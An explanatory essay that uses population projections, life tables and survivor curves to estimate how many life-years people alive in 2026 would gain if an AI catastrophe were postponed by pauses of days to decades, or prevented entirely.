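# How many years of life people alive today gain if an AI catastrophe is postponed

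## What is counted, and the rule for counting it

Some researchers fear that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could kill everyone. Pausing or slowing its development would at least delay such a catastrophe, which would give people alive today more time. We can calculate how much from population and mortality statistics.

Suppose the catastrophe would kill everyone today but is postponed by exactly one year. The delay saves no lives, because everyone still alive in a year dies then. But it gives more than eight billion people up to a year of extra life each, so the number of lives saved cannot be the right measure of what they gain.

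Britain's Committee on the Medical Effects of Air Pollutants met the same difficulty when it estimated the harm from airborne particles. Its 2010 report, *The Mortality Effects of Long-Term Exposure to Particulate Air Pollution*, rejects the phrase "lives saved" as strictly wrong, because cleaner air postpones deaths rather than preventing them. *The brave new world of lives sacrificed and saved*, a paper on how epidemiologists interpret risk estimates, makes the same objection to counts of deaths avoided. The committee preferred to count years of life, because the number of deaths alone leaves out how old people were when they died, and so how much life each of them lost. It estimated that particles in the United Kingdom in 2008 had an effect equivalent to nearly 29,000 deaths and a loss of 340,000 years of life.

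That second figure is in life-years. A life-year is one year lived by one person, so two people who each live six months longer gain one life-year between them. The count includes only present people, meaning everyone alive in mid-2026. There are about 8.30 billion of them, according to INED's *All countries*, a table that the French demographic institute draws from United Nations projections.

The default date, T, is the number of years from now at which the catastrophe would strike if nobody did anything about it. The delay, D, is the number of years by which some action postpones it. Prevention means that the catastrophe never happens, so people die only of other causes.

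A delay of D years gains people alive today at most D times 8.30 billion life-years. The actual gain is smaller because about 64 million people die each year even without a catastrophe, at the rate of 7.7 deaths per 1,000 people in INED's table, and anyone who would have died before the default date gains nothing from postponing it. Calculating the gain therefore requires knowing how many people alive today would still be alive at each future date, which a life table gives.

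### Life tables

A life table uses the death rate at each age to calculate the average number of years left. *United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026) starts with 100,000 imaginary newborns and applies to them, at each age, the probability of dying at that age in 2024. The probability is 0.5531 per cent in the first year of life, so 553 die and 99,447 reach their first birthday. In the second year it is 0.0401 per cent, so another 40 die. Repeating this for each year of age leaves 98,950 survivors at age 20, 78,082 at 70, 25,811 at 90 and 2,116 at 100.

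The next step is to convert the number of survivors into years lived. Of the 78,082 people who reach 70, 1,414 die before 71. If those 1,414 live for half the year on average, the whole group lives 77,375 life-years (demographers usually say "person-years") between the two birthdays. Adding up the life-years for every age from 70 onwards gives 1,247,956, and dividing by the 78,082 people who reach 70 gives a remaining life expectancy of 16.0 years at that age.

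A 70-year-old can expect to die at about 86, while the same table gives a newborn a life expectancy of only 79.0 years. Both figures come from the same death rates, but the newborn's average includes the 21,918 members of the original group who die before 70. Their average age at death is 54, calculated by subtracting one of the table's totals from another. The average for people who are already 70 includes only later deaths. COMEAP explains that remaining life expectancy falls with age, but by less than one year for each year lived. In the American table, it falls by 63 years over the first 70.

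Very few people die at exactly the age that a life expectancy figure indicates. Our World in Data's *Life expectancy* (2017) gives the example of South Africa, where infants born in 2009 had a life expectancy of 52.2 years, although most would die much earlier or much later. Because ages at death vary so widely, the column of survivors is more useful than the column of averages for valuing a delay.

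The American table is a period table, which shows how long people would live if one year's death rates applied to them for the rest of their lives. A cohort table follows people born in a given year and uses the death rates they actually meet as they age. For people still alive, the future rates have to be projected. *Period and cohort life expectancy explained* (2023), from the United Kingdom's Office for National Statistics (ONS), gives the example of a person aged 65 in 2020. A period table uses the 2020 death rates for ages 65, 66, 67 and so on, while a cohort table uses the 2020 rate for age 65, the 2021 rate for age 66, the 2022 rate for age 67 and so on. The two tables give the same life expectancy only if death rates never change.

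For people born in England and Wales between 1950 and 2000, the agency found that cohort life expectancy at birth is around 8 to 10 years higher than period life expectancy, because death rates fell during their lifetimes and the agency projects further falls. The United Nations also projects that average life expectancy worldwide will rise, from 73.3 years in 2024 to 77.4 in 2054, according to Dawn's *World population to peak at 10.3 billion in 2080s, United Nations says* (2024).

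In principle, the cohort table is the right one for valuing a delay. *A new perspective on population aging* (Sanderson and Scherbov, 2007) equates the years a person can expect to have left with cohort life expectancy, but notes that period tables are much more widely available. A period table also requires no guess about future medicine. But if death rates keep falling, more of the people alive today will be alive at any later date than a period table implies, so the table understates what a delay would give them. The understatement is slight for a catastrophe due next year and grows with the default date, because small annual improvements have longer to add up.

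### Three people and a ten-year delay

A world of three people shows how the default date affects the gain. Suppose that without a catastrophe they would live 5, 30 and 60 more years, roughly the American averages for people aged 89, 52 and 20. For now, each person's date of death is certain. Some action delays the catastrophe by 10 years.

If the default date is now, the 89-year-old gains 5 years before dying of other causes, and the 52-year-old and the 20-year-old each gain the full 10, for a total of 25 life-years. If the default date is 20 years away, the 89-year-old will already have died and gains nothing, while the other two gain 10 years each, for a total of 20. If it is 50 years away, only the 20-year-old will still be alive, at age 70, and the total gain is 10 life-years.

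| Default date | Gain to the 89-year-old | Gain to the 52-year-old | Gain to the 20-year-old | Total from a 10-year delay | Total from prevention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 5 | 10 | 10 | 25 | 95 |
| In 20 years | 0 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
| In 50 years | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Every total for the delay is below 30, which is three people times ten years. The share of prevention's benefit that the delay provides also changes from row to row. A catastrophe due now would take 95 life-years from the three people, and the delay saves about a quarter of them. In the last row the delay saves all the life-years at stake, because the one remaining person would have died at the end of those ten years anyway.

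### The area rule

The reasoning in the example works for any number of people. Take someone who would die of other causes X years from now. With a catastrophe at T, that person lives for X years or T years, whichever is shorter, which mathematicians write as min(X, T). With the catastrophe moved to T + D, the person lives min(X, T + D) years. The gain is the difference:

min(X, T + D) − min(X, T)

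A person gains no years if they would have died before T, D years if they would have outlived T + D, and X − T years if they would have died in between.

We can total the gains of 8.30 billion people without adding them one at a time by using the survivor curve, S(t), the number of present people who would still be alive t years from now if no catastrophe came. Medical statisticians use such curves to measure how much life a treatment gives patients within a limited period. Royston and Parmar (2013) explain in *Restricted mean survival time* that the average time people live up to a cut-off date equals the area under their survival curve from the start to that date. Their curve shows the proportion of patients still alive, so multiplying by the number of people turns the average into a total. The life-years that present people live between now and a catastrophe at T therefore equal the area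 under S(t) from 0 to T.

This is because S(t) people are alive on a day t years from now, and together they live S(t) days of life that day. Adding these up over all future days gives the area.

The rest is subtraction. With the delay, the present people live the area from 0 to T + D, and without it they live the area from 0 to T. The part before T is common to both and cancels, which leaves

gain = ∫ S(t) dt, from t = T to t = T + D.

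The gain from a delay is the area under the survivor curve between the old date and the new one. When this area is an average per patient, statisticians call it "window mean survival time". *On window mean survival time with interval-censored data* (2025) defines the term as the area under the survival curve between two chosen times and credits the measure to Paukner and Chappell (2021).

In the three-person world, the survivor curve falls in steps. It is 3 for the first 5 years, 2 until year 30 and 1 until year 60. The area under the curve between now and year 10 is 3 × 5 plus 2 × 5, or 25, as before.

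Prevention has no new date, so the area runs on until the last of the present people has died:

R(T) = ∫ S(t) dt, from t = T onwards.

The stake, R(T), is the number of life-years that people alive today would have had after time T but lose if the catastrophe strikes then. Postponing the catastrophe from T to T + D therefore gains them R(T) − R(T + D) life-years, so two successive ten-year delays gain as much as one twenty-year delay. When T is zero, dividing the stake by the number of people gives their average remaining life expectancy, which Hersch defined in 1944 under the name "potential life years", as Sanderson and Scherbov recount.

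The number of people alive today who are still living can only fall, so simple multiplication gives limits on the gain. The gain is at most D × S(T), the delay times the number still alive at the old date, and at least D × S(T + D), the delay times the number still alive at the new date. For a delay of a few months, the two limits are nearly equal.

To draw the curve S(t) for a real population, we multiply the number of people at each age by the share who survive t more years, then add the results. The shares come from a life table. For example, Arias and colleagues divide the 43,776 survivors at age 85 by the 98,950 at age 20 and find that a 20-year-old has a 44.2 per cent chance of reaching 85. COMEAP also calculated survival separately for each age group in the British population, although its forecasts include people born after the starting year.

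Treating each person's remaining life expectancy as a fixed date of death, as the three-person example did, can cause large errors. In the American figures, a 70-year-old has 16.0 years left on average. If every 70-year-old died exactly 16 years from now, a ten-year delay would give each of them 10 years if the default date is now, 6 years if it is ten years off and none if it is twenty years off. Applying the area rule to the life table gives averages of 8.9, 5.5 and 1.5 years. Some 70-year-olds die within the decade and cannot use all of an immediate delay, while about a third live past 90 and benefit from one that starts in twenty years.

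### What the rule assumes

The area rule applies to a catastrophe that kills everyone at once. If it killed a random half of the people alive and left the others' prospects unchanged, a delay would be worth half as much. For a slow catastrophe, one draws a survivor curve for the world with the delay and another for the world without it, then measures the area between them. Royston and Parmar compare two groups of patients in a trial this way. The area rule is the special case in which the curves are identical until T, when the curve without the delay drops to zero and the other continues until T + D.

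The rule also requires death rates to be the same whether or not the delay happens. A halt to AI development that also held back new medical treatments would lower the survivor curve during the years it added, and a halt that led to war would lower it further. The delay must also leave the danger unchanged. If people used the extra time to make the catastrophe less likely, they would also gain some of the value of preventing it, and the area between T and T + D would understate the delay's benefit.

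Every life-year counts equally, whether a child or a 95-year-old lives it, in good health or bad, next year or in sixty years. Other weightings are possible, and the choice can affect the result more than the demographic detail does. When COMEAP tested how sensitive its estimates of life-years gained from a cut in pollution were to its assumptions, giving later years less weight than earlier ones (discounting) changed the results strongly, while assumptions about how quickly mortality risks fall after the cut made relatively little difference.

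## A catastrophe today, prevented for good

Suppose the catastrophe would strike today and some action prevents it permanently. In the notation above, T is zero and the delay never ends. Everyone alive keeps the whole of their remaining life, so the total gain, R(0), is the upper limit for every other case. At today's death rates, R(0) is about 372 billion life-years, or an average of 44.8 years for each of the 8.30 billion people alive today. If death rates fall as the United Nations projects, it is closer to 400 billion.

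### The population and the life table

The calculation needs the number of people at each age and a life table for the whole world. Both come from *World Population Prospects 2024*, which the UN Population Division still presents as its main edition. The next revision should appear in July 2027, according to Visic. Visic's *Population Pyramids for the World and 195 Countries* reproduces the UN's figures for each five-year age group on 1 July 2026, and *Life expectancy*, from the statistics site GeoRank, reproduces the world life table for the same year. The 2026 figures are projections, because the UN's estimates for past years stop at 2023.

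The world's population is young. Half of all people are under 31.1, almost a quarter are under 15, and only 10.6 per cent are 65 or older. Death rates at most of these ages are very low. In GeoRank's table, the chance of dying within a year is 2.59 per cent for a newborn, 0.06 per cent at age 12, and 0.16 per cent at 30. It reaches 1.03 per cent at 60 and 5.86 per cent at 80. Of 100 newborns, 83 would reach 60 and 49 would reach 80. The survivor curve therefore falls slowly at first, because few people alive today will die in the next decade or two.

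The World Health Organization released its latest estimates, covering 2000 to 2023, on 2 October (WHO 2026). They put world life expectancy at 73.4 years in 2019 and 73.3 in 2023, as reported in Global Issues' *Global life expectancy bounces back to near pre-pandemic levels, WHO says* (2026). The UN's figures are 72.6 and 73.2. The close match for 2023 is weaker support than it would be if the estimates were independent, because the two organisations share some of their data. In an account of the methods behind its earlier life tables, WHO explains that it uses the UN's population estimates from the 2024 revision for almost every member state.

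### From one age group to the whole curve

Visic's table has 604.7 million people aged 35 to 39. For simplicity, we can treat them all as 37½. In the life table, 92.7 per cent of newborns reach 37 and 92.5 per cent reach 38, so about 92.6 per cent reach 37½. About 90.05 per cent reach 47½. Dividing 90.05 by 92.6 gives a 97.2 per cent chance of living another ten years, which leaves 588 million of the group alive in 2036.

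The later decades are calculated the same way. By 2046 the group is 57½, an age that 85.05 per cent of newborns would reach, so 91.8 per cent of the group, or 555 million people, are still alive. That falls to 488 million at 67½, 363 million at 77½ and 169 million at 87½. About 22 million reach 97½.

In symbols, if P(a) is the number of people now aged a, and l(a) is the share of newborns who survive to age a, then

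S(t) = Σ P(a) × l(a + t) / l(a),

where the sum runs over all the age groups. GeoRank's table stops at age 100, where 1.39 per cent of newborns are still alive. Extending it by letting death rates go on rising adds almost nothing to the total.

| Years from now | Year | People now aged 35–39 still alive (millions) | All present people still alive, S(t) (billions) | Share of present people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
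| 0 | 2026 | 605 | 8.30 | 100% |
| 10 | 2036 | 588 | 7.62 | 92% |
| 20 | 2046 | 555 | 6.78 | 82% |
| 30 | 2056 | 488 | 5.81 | 70% |
| 40 | 2066 | 363 | 4.74 | 57% |
| 50 | 2076 | 169 | 3.60 | 43% |
| 60 | 2086 | 22 | 2.46 | 30% |
| 70 | 2096 | under 1 | 1.41 | 17% |
| 80 | 2106 | 0 | 0.57 | 7% |
| 90 | 2116 | 0 | 0.11 | 1% |

About 680 million of the people alive today die in the first ten years, or 68 million a year. That is slightly more than the 64 million people who die each year now, because the group grows older and no newborns join it. Deaths peak between 40 and 60 years from now, at more than 110 million a year. After about 45 years, half of the people alive today have died.

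The total number of life-years at stake is the area under this curve. The area for each decade is roughly ten years times the average of the number of people alive at its start and at its end. The first decade contributes 10 × (8.30 + 7.62) / 2, or 79.6 billion life-years, and all the decades together contribute about 372 billion.

### Whose years they are

Another way to calculate the total is to multiply the number of people in each age group by their remaining life expectancy and add the results, which also shows how the years divide by age. People aged 37½ have 41.15 years left on average, so the 604.7 million people aged 35 to 39 have 24.9 billion life-years left between them. The sum for all age groups is again 372 billion, because both methods add up the same years in a different order.

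| Age now | People (billions) | Average years left | Life-years (billions) | Share of all life-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 2.67 | 66.5 | 177.4 | 48% |
| 20–39 | 2.43 | 48.1 | 117.2 | 32% |
| 40–64 | 2.32 | 28.7 | 66.7 | 18% |
| 65 and over | 0.88 | 12.1 | 10.6 | 3% |

People under 20 make up a third of the population and have nearly half of the remaining life-years. People aged 65 and over make up more than a tenth and have about 3 per cent. Using a single world life table introduces an error in how long today's children are expected to live, which could therefore change the total a good deal. A similar error for old people would barely change it.

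### One life table for the whole world

The world death rate at each age is an average over everyone who is that age today. Africans make up a large share of the infants in that average but few of the 80-year-olds, because Africa's population is young. According to Visic, the median age is 19.5 in Africa, 32.8 in Asia and 43.1 in Europe. The calculation therefore estimates a Nigerian child's chances of dying in old age from death rates that mostly describe old people in Asia, Europe and the Americas.

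Those rates are too favourable to the child. Visic's *Life Expectancy by Country, 2026* lists life expectancy at birth as 55.0 years in Nigeria and 85.1 in Japan. Much of that difference comes from deaths in childhood, but a large gap remains among adults. A 30-year-old can expect another 37 years in Nigeria and nearly 56 in Japan, according to GeoRank's figures, whereas the world table gives 48 for both.

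Using a single world life table probably overstates the total by roughly 2 or 3 per cent. In Africa's ten most populous countries, a 30-year-old can expect to live to about 71 on average, weighted by population, compared with 78 in the world table. If the gap is similar at other ages, the world table overestimates the remaining life of Africa's 1.58 billion people by about 10 billion life-years. It underestimates the remaining life of Europeans and North Americans, who outlive the world average, but by only two or three billion life-years, because there are fewer of them and they are older. The errors for Asia's countries roughly cancel, leaving a small overestimate.

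A separate calculation for each country would remove this error and show how much the years lost per person vary between countries. Although each would count as one death, a 30-year-old in Japan would lose about 18 more years of life than a 30-year-old in Nigeria.

### Falling death rates, and a check against the UN's projections

But the calculation also holds death rates at their 2026 level for the next century. This lowers the total, because the UN expects world life expectancy at birth to rise from 73.8 years in 2026 to 77.0 in 2050 and 81.7 in 2100, according to Visic.

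The UN's projections of population by age offer a way to measure the effect. The people aged t and over in the year 2026 + t are exactly the present people who are still alive, because anyone born after mid-2026 will be younger than t. Migration doesn't affect the count, which covers the whole world.

The survivor curve at constant death rates is only about 2 per cent below the UN's projection for mid-2050, when people alive today will be 24 or older. GeoRank gives the UN's total for that year as 9.67 billion people, and *How many children under 5 worldwide?* (Liu, 2024), a summary of the UN's age-group totals, puts 3.25 billion of them under 25. That leaves 6.42 billion people aged 25 and over, who are at least a year old today. The survivor curve gives 6.28 billion, leaving out today's babies under one.

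For later dates, the published figures cover only older people, all of whom are already alive today. The United Nations expects 2.2 billion people aged 65 and over by the late 2070s. For 2100, it expects a world population of 10.2 billion, and Inter Press Service cites a UN projection that 9.3 per cent will be 80 or older, which makes about 0.95 billion people.

| Date | Group | UN projection (billions) | At 2026 death rates (billions) | UN figure is higher by |
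|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2050 | Aged 25 and over | 6.42 | 6.28 | 2% |
| Late 2070s | Aged 65 and over | 2.2 | 1.87 | about 18% |
| 2100 | Aged 80 and over | 0.95 | 0.59 | about 60% |

The gap widens partly because more time passes and partly because each comparison covers an older group than the last. The UN expects large gains in life expectancy at older ages. According to Inter Press Service, remaining life expectancy should reach 22 years at age 65 and 11 years at age 80 by the end of the century, compared with 17.9 and 8.5 years in the 2026 table.

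Interpolating between the gaps at these three dates, with a small allowance for people alive today who are too young to appear in the later counts, adds roughly 25 billion life-years. The total rises from 372 billion to just under 400 billion, or about 48 years per person. Because the UN projects each country separately and then adds the results, the 25 billion already includes the correction for using a single world table. Without that correction, falling death rates would add more.

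Nearly all the extra life-years come late. Up to 2050, the higher curve gives less than 2 billion more life-years than the lower one, out of about 180 billion that present people live in that time. The choice of curve therefore hardly matters for a catastrophe that is due soon and postponed briefly, but it changes the answer for prevention by about 7 per cent.

The higher curve, however, depends on a forecast. The UN's central projection is the median of many thousands of simulations, as the Pew Research Center explains, and death rates do not always keep falling. World life expectancy dropped from 72.6 years in 2019 to 70.9 in 2021 during the COVID-19 pandemic, and had recovered to 73.2 by 2023. The lower curve requires no forecast of death rates, so it is the more cautious basis for comparing delays. But it depends on which year's life table is used, and a 2021 table would have treated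 the pandemic's death rates as permanent.

### Two published shortcuts

Both published estimates below subtract an age from a life expectancy instead of using the survivor curve. The usual case for preventing human extinction relies on the vast number of people who might live in the future. Gregory Lewis (2018), in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, asked how much preventing extinction is worth if only people who already exist count. With 7.6 billion people alive, a mean age of 38 and a world life expectancy of 70.5 years, Lewis calculated that people would lose an average of 32.5 years each if everyone died tomorrow, or 247 billion life-years in total. Lewis called this calculation very naive.

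The mean age used, 38, is too high by about four years or more. The age groups in Visic's table imply a mean of 34.3 in 2026, and the mean in 2018 must have been lower because the world's population is ageing. The life expectancy used is too low, since the UN now puts the 2018 figure at 72.4.

Even with better inputs, the estimate is too low. Subtracting a mean age of 34.3 from the 2026 life expectancy at birth of 73.8 gives 39.5 years each, 5.3 years less than the correct average of 44.8. Subtraction gives too low a number because people who have already survived to a given age have a higher expected age at death than newborns. A 37-year-old's expected age at death is 78.6, which leaves 41.6 years, but subtraction gives 36.8. An 80-year-old's is 88.5, which leaves 8.5 years, but subtraction gives minus 6.2. Averaged over everyone now alive, the expected age at death is 79.1.

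These errors account for most of the difference between 247 billion and 372 billion life-years. Population growth since 2018 accounts for about 23 billion. The other 102 billion comes from an extra 12.3 years per person. Of those years, 3.7 come from the lower mean age, 3.3 from the higher life expectancy (part of which is real improvement since 2018) and 5.3 from replacing the subtraction with a life table.

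Lewis then assumed a 1 per cent risk of extinction this century, spread evenly over the years, and a project costing $1 billion a year that would cut the risk to 0.99 per cent. On those assumptions, saving a life-year costs between $1,500 and $26,000, with a mean of $9,200. Raising the number of life-years at stake from 247 billion to 372 billion would reduce the cost by about a third.

A comment on Lewis's essay describes a model from the Centre for Effective Altruism in which a very similar amount is at stake, 245 billion health-adjusted years of life. The agreement is a coincidence, since the model multiplies the 9.8 billion people projected to be alive in 2050, many of them not yet born, by an assumed loss of 25 such years each.

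Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, starts from an average of 40 remaining years in a model where successful AI also ends ageing. Bostrom explains in a footnote that life expectancy at birth is roughly 73 years and the median age is a little over 30, and rounds the difference to 40. For 8.30 billion people, this gives 332 billion life-years, about 11 per cent below the life-table total.

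This is much closer than Lewis's estimate, although the method has the same flaw. One reason is that Bostrom subtracts the median age, 31.1, while Lewis subtracted the mean, 34.3, which is higher because a minority of people are much older. Using the median recovers 3.2 of the 5.3 years that the method loses, and exact inputs would give 42.7 years. Rounding down to 40 then cancels most of that improvement.

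A better quick estimate is the remaining life expectancy at the mean age, 34, which GeoRank's table puts at 44.3 years. This is within about 1 per cent of the full calculation. The method works because remaining life expectancy falls almost in a straight line over the ages of most living people, from 69 years at age 7½ to 20 years at age 62½. When a quantity changes in a straight line with age, its average over a population equals its value at the mean age. Using the median age, 31, gives 47.1 years, which is too high.

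## A pause of six months or a year before an imminent catastrophe

The standard example of a short delay is the pause proposed in *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter published on 22 March by the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The institute called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Laboratories and outside experts were to use the time to agree on safety rules, and independent auditors would check that developers followed them. More than 31,000 people signed, but no pause followed, as The Guardian (2023) reported six months later.

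The letter raised the possibility of losing control of civilisation, but it did not claim that a catastrophe was imminent. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) accepts that six months would not be enough to build the rules and institutions the letter called for.

Proposals for delays of similar length returned in 2026. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, describes a fallback plan in case governments cannot agree on a global pause. Leading companies that take safety seriously would pause for as long as their lead over the next competitor lasts. Alexander gives leads of six months and two months as examples. Dario Amodei (2026), who runs the AI company Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slower progress rather than a halt. He thinks that even "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability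 could greatly reduce the risk. He also thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones.

The main purpose of the extra time in these proposals is safety work. But people would also gain those months of life, even if the safety work achieved nothing. To measure this gain alone, we can suppose, only for the arithmetic, that without a pause a catastrophe would certainly kill everyone today, and that a pause postpones it by exactly the pause's length. If no catastrophe was coming, the pause adds no years of life.

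### A day, six months and a year

Only a small share of people alive today would die during so short a delay, so the total gain is very close to the length of the delay times 8.30 billion people. A one-day delay gains 8.30 billion days, or 22.7 million life-years. For comparison, COMEAP estimated that a year of particle pollution in the United Kingdom caused the loss of 340,000 years of life, about as much as a 22-minute delay would gain.

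A delay of a year would give people alive today at most 8.30 billion life-years. Just over 60 million of them would die of other causes during that year. (This is slightly below the 64 million deaths in the world each year, because some of those are of babies born during the year.) If these deaths are spread evenly through the year, the people who die miss half of it on average, or about 30 million life-years in total. That leaves a gain of 8.27 billion life-years.

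A six-month pause would give people alive today at most 4.15 billion more life-years, if none of them died during it. About 30 million would die during the pause, each missing three months of it on average. This reduces the gain by less than 8 million life-years, to 4.14 billion.

At each age, the average gain from a one-year pause is one year minus half the chance of dying that year, as given in the world life table. The correction for these deaths is small because few people die in any one year, even in old age.

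| Age now | Chance of dying within a year | Average gain from a one-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.06% | 365 days |
| 30 | 0.16% | 365 days |
| 60 | 1.03% | 363 days |
| 80 | 5.86% | 354 days |
| Early 90s | about 18% | about 330 days |

The average 80-year-old gains 97 per cent of a one-year delay, and about 180 of the 182 days in a six-month delay. Newborns also have a fairly high risk of dying within the year, 2.59 per cent. Many of these deaths come in the first weeks of life, so halving that figure would understate the average share of the year lost, but the average newborn still gains at least 355 days.

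Older people would therefore receive a larger share of the benefit from a short delay than from prevention. People aged 65 and over would receive about 10 per cent of the life-years gained from a one-year delay, close to their share of the population, but only 3 per cent of those gained from prevention. People under 20 would receive 32 per cent of the life-years from the delay and 48 per cent of those from prevention. An 80-year-old, who has 8.5 years left on average, would gain more than a tenth as much from a one-year delay as from prevention, and a 30-year-old about a fiftieth as much.

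### Why this is not eight billion lives saved

Holden Karnofsky's *Debating myself on whether “extra lives lived” are as good* describes preventing human extinction in several ways, the most modest of which is "saving 8 billion lives." The phrase is reasonable for prevention, because everyone keeps the rest of their life, 44.8 years on average.

The same phrase would exaggerate the gain from a one-year delay by a factor of 45, because each person receives one year instead of 44.8. For a six-month delay, the factor would be 90. The number of "lives saved" would also be the same whether the delay lasted a day or a decade. Postponing the catastrophe by a year ten times in a row would count as saving 80 billion lives in a population of 8.3 billion.

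A one-year delay gains people alive today 8.27 billion life-years. If they lived out their lives, they would have an average of 44.8 years left, so the gain equals the years that about 185 million of them, with the same mix of ages as the whole population, would have left.

| Delay | Life-years gained | Equivalent in average remaining lives | Share of prevention |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 22.7 million | 0.5 million | 0.006% |
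| Six months | 4.14 billion | 92 million | 1.1% |
| One year | 8.27 billion | 185 million | 2.2% |
| Two years | 16.5 billion | 368 million | 4.4% |

If death rates fall as the United Nations projects, people alive today have about 48 years left on average. This barely changes the number of years gained from a one-year delay, but that gain then equals the remaining years of about 170 million average people, or 2.1 per cent of the gain from preventing the catastrophe.

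These equivalents depend on whose remaining life is used as the unit. The same 8.27 billion life-years equal the remaining lives of about 124 million people under 20, or of about 970 million 80-year-olds. A statement that a year's delay is "worth 185 million lives" should therefore include the word "average" and explain it, or readers will take it to mean that 185 million people survive the catastrophe, when nobody does.

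### Why the gain is not zero

A delay would give people more time to live, though some might conclude that it is worth nothing because everyone alive when the catastrophe comes still dies.

An extra year of life is a gain, whatever the person dies of at the end of it. Everyone alive today will die eventually, with or without a catastrophe. If the certainty of a later death made extra time worthless, preventing the catastrophe would be worthless too, and so would any medical treatment, since doctors can only postpone their patients' deaths.

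The argument also fails for repeated delays. A hundred one-year delays in a row would let almost everyone alive today live out their lives, which is as much as preventing the catastrophe could do for them. If each delay were worth nothing, all hundred together would be worth nothing, and so would preventing the catastrophe.

A short delay would prevent only a small part of the loss. After a one-year delay, a catastrophe would still take about 364 billion of the original 372 billion life-years. This is a reason to prefer prevention where people can choose it, and to want a second year's delay after the first.

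### Delays in a row

Successive delays together gain exactly as much as one delay of the same total length. With ten one-year delays, for example, the first gains R(0) − R(1), the second gains R(1) − R(2), and so on. When these gains are added, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving R(0) − R(10), the gain from a single ten-year delay.

Each year of postponement adds slightly less life than the one before, because fewer of the people alive today are still living. The figures below come from spreading the first decade's 680 million deaths over its ten years, with slightly more deaths each year as the group ages.

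| One-year delay | Life-years gained (billions) | Running total (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 8.27 | 8.3 |
| Second | 8.21 | 16.5 |
| Third | 8.14 | 24.6 |
| Fifth | 8.01 | 40.7 |
| Tenth | 7.66 | 79.7 |

The tenth year is worth about 7 per cent less than the first. (The total is slightly above the 79.6 billion calculated earlier for the first decade, because yearly steps follow the bend in the curve more closely than a single ten-year step.)

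The sum works only if every delay counts the same people. Valuing each new delay by the population at the time would include children born since 2026. Because the world's population is growing, each year would then be worth more than the last, and the ten values would add up to more than present people gain.

Olle Häggström (2026), a mathematical statistician who signed the 2023 letter, adds up delays in this way in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He was responding to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, in which Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), promises that the company will wait 14 days after training each new model that advances the state of the art before using it in research to make later models more capable. Häggström supposes that six more generations of models would come before AI escaped human control, and that no progress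 would happen during the waits. The total delay would then be 84 days.

An extra 84 days for everyone alive today adds up to 1.9 billion life-years, or about 43 million average remaining lives. Häggström would normally be grateful for three extra months of life, but finds the offer wholly inadequate because Anthropic could abandon the project instead. Both reactions are consistent with the arithmetic, since 84 days is about half of 1 per cent of what preventing the catastrophe would give.

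### When a pause buys less time than it lasts

Häggström assumes that nothing advances during a wait, which he acknowledges is generous. Research that continues during a pause can make up some of the lost time, and only the delay that remains adds to people's lives.

Eli Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) gives estimates from a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Postponing a pretraining run, the long first stage of training an AI, by six weeks while other research continues would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. Lifland thinks the true delay is slightly longer. If a catastrophe were also delayed by two or three days, people alive today would gain 45 to 68 million life-years. Delaying the catastrophe by six weeks would give them about 950 million.

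Waits that apply to every new model gain more time, because the delays add up from one model to the next. Lifland estimates that 14-day waits throughout the period of rapid progress would postpone the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei has also proposed legally required waits of 60 to 90 days. If these started in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, they would postpone the same milestone by about 3.5 to 5 months. Postponing a catastrophe by as much would gain roughly 2.4 to 3.5 billion life-years. The estimated delays are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty, and a catastrophe need not arrive at the same time as the milestone.

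The 2023 letter, too, asked for a pause only in training the most powerful systems, so other AI research could have continued. A six-month pause could therefore have delayed a catastrophe by less than six months, and 4.14 billion life-years is best read as the value of a six-month postponement rather than of the pause itself. Lifland's estimate is a poor guide to how much delay the letter's pause would have caused, because it concerns the postponement of a single training run, while the pause would have covered every leading laboratory and lasted more than four times as long.

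## A halt of ten or twenty years, and why the default date matters

Some plans would hold back AI for far longer than a year. In 2024 the campaign group ControlAI published *A Narrow Path*, a plan to stop anyone from building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at every mental task) for at least 20 years. Countries would first pass laws and set up institutions to prevent the development of AI that people cannot control. They would then create international institutions to keep rivalry between countries from breaking the ban. Once these were in place, researchers would work out how to build very powerful AI that stays under human control.

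Others would slow development instead of stopping it. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Thomas Larsen, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, wants the development of superintelligence to take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year. If a catastrophe would otherwise come at the end of that single year, stretching development to ten years would delay it by nine, and people alive today would gain about 71 billion life-years.

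*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). It bans the development of superintelligence and is "of unlimited duration", with a review by member countries every three years. A country could leave on 12 months' notice, but during that time it would have to hand over or disable its large clusters of AI chips. Other countries could still use force against it if it went on to develop superintelligence.

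Bostrom points out that Yudkowsky and Soares nevertheless seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where both work, proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China restrict AI training and research until development could go ahead without catastrophic risks.

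A ban that outlasts everyone alive today is worth as much to them as prevention, even if a later generation lifts it. A ban that ends sooner is only a delay, even if it was written to be permanent. In their annotations, Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of the 1987 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to ban intermediate-range nuclear missiles. It had no end date, but the United States withdrew in 2019, after 32 years.

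### What each delay gains

Suppose again that the catastrophe is certain to come on the default date unless someone acts, and that a halt postpones it by the halt's full length because development resumes where it stopped. If the default date is ten years away, in 2036, a 20-year halt that begins today postpones the catastrophe to 2056. The extra years of life then run from 2036 to 2056.

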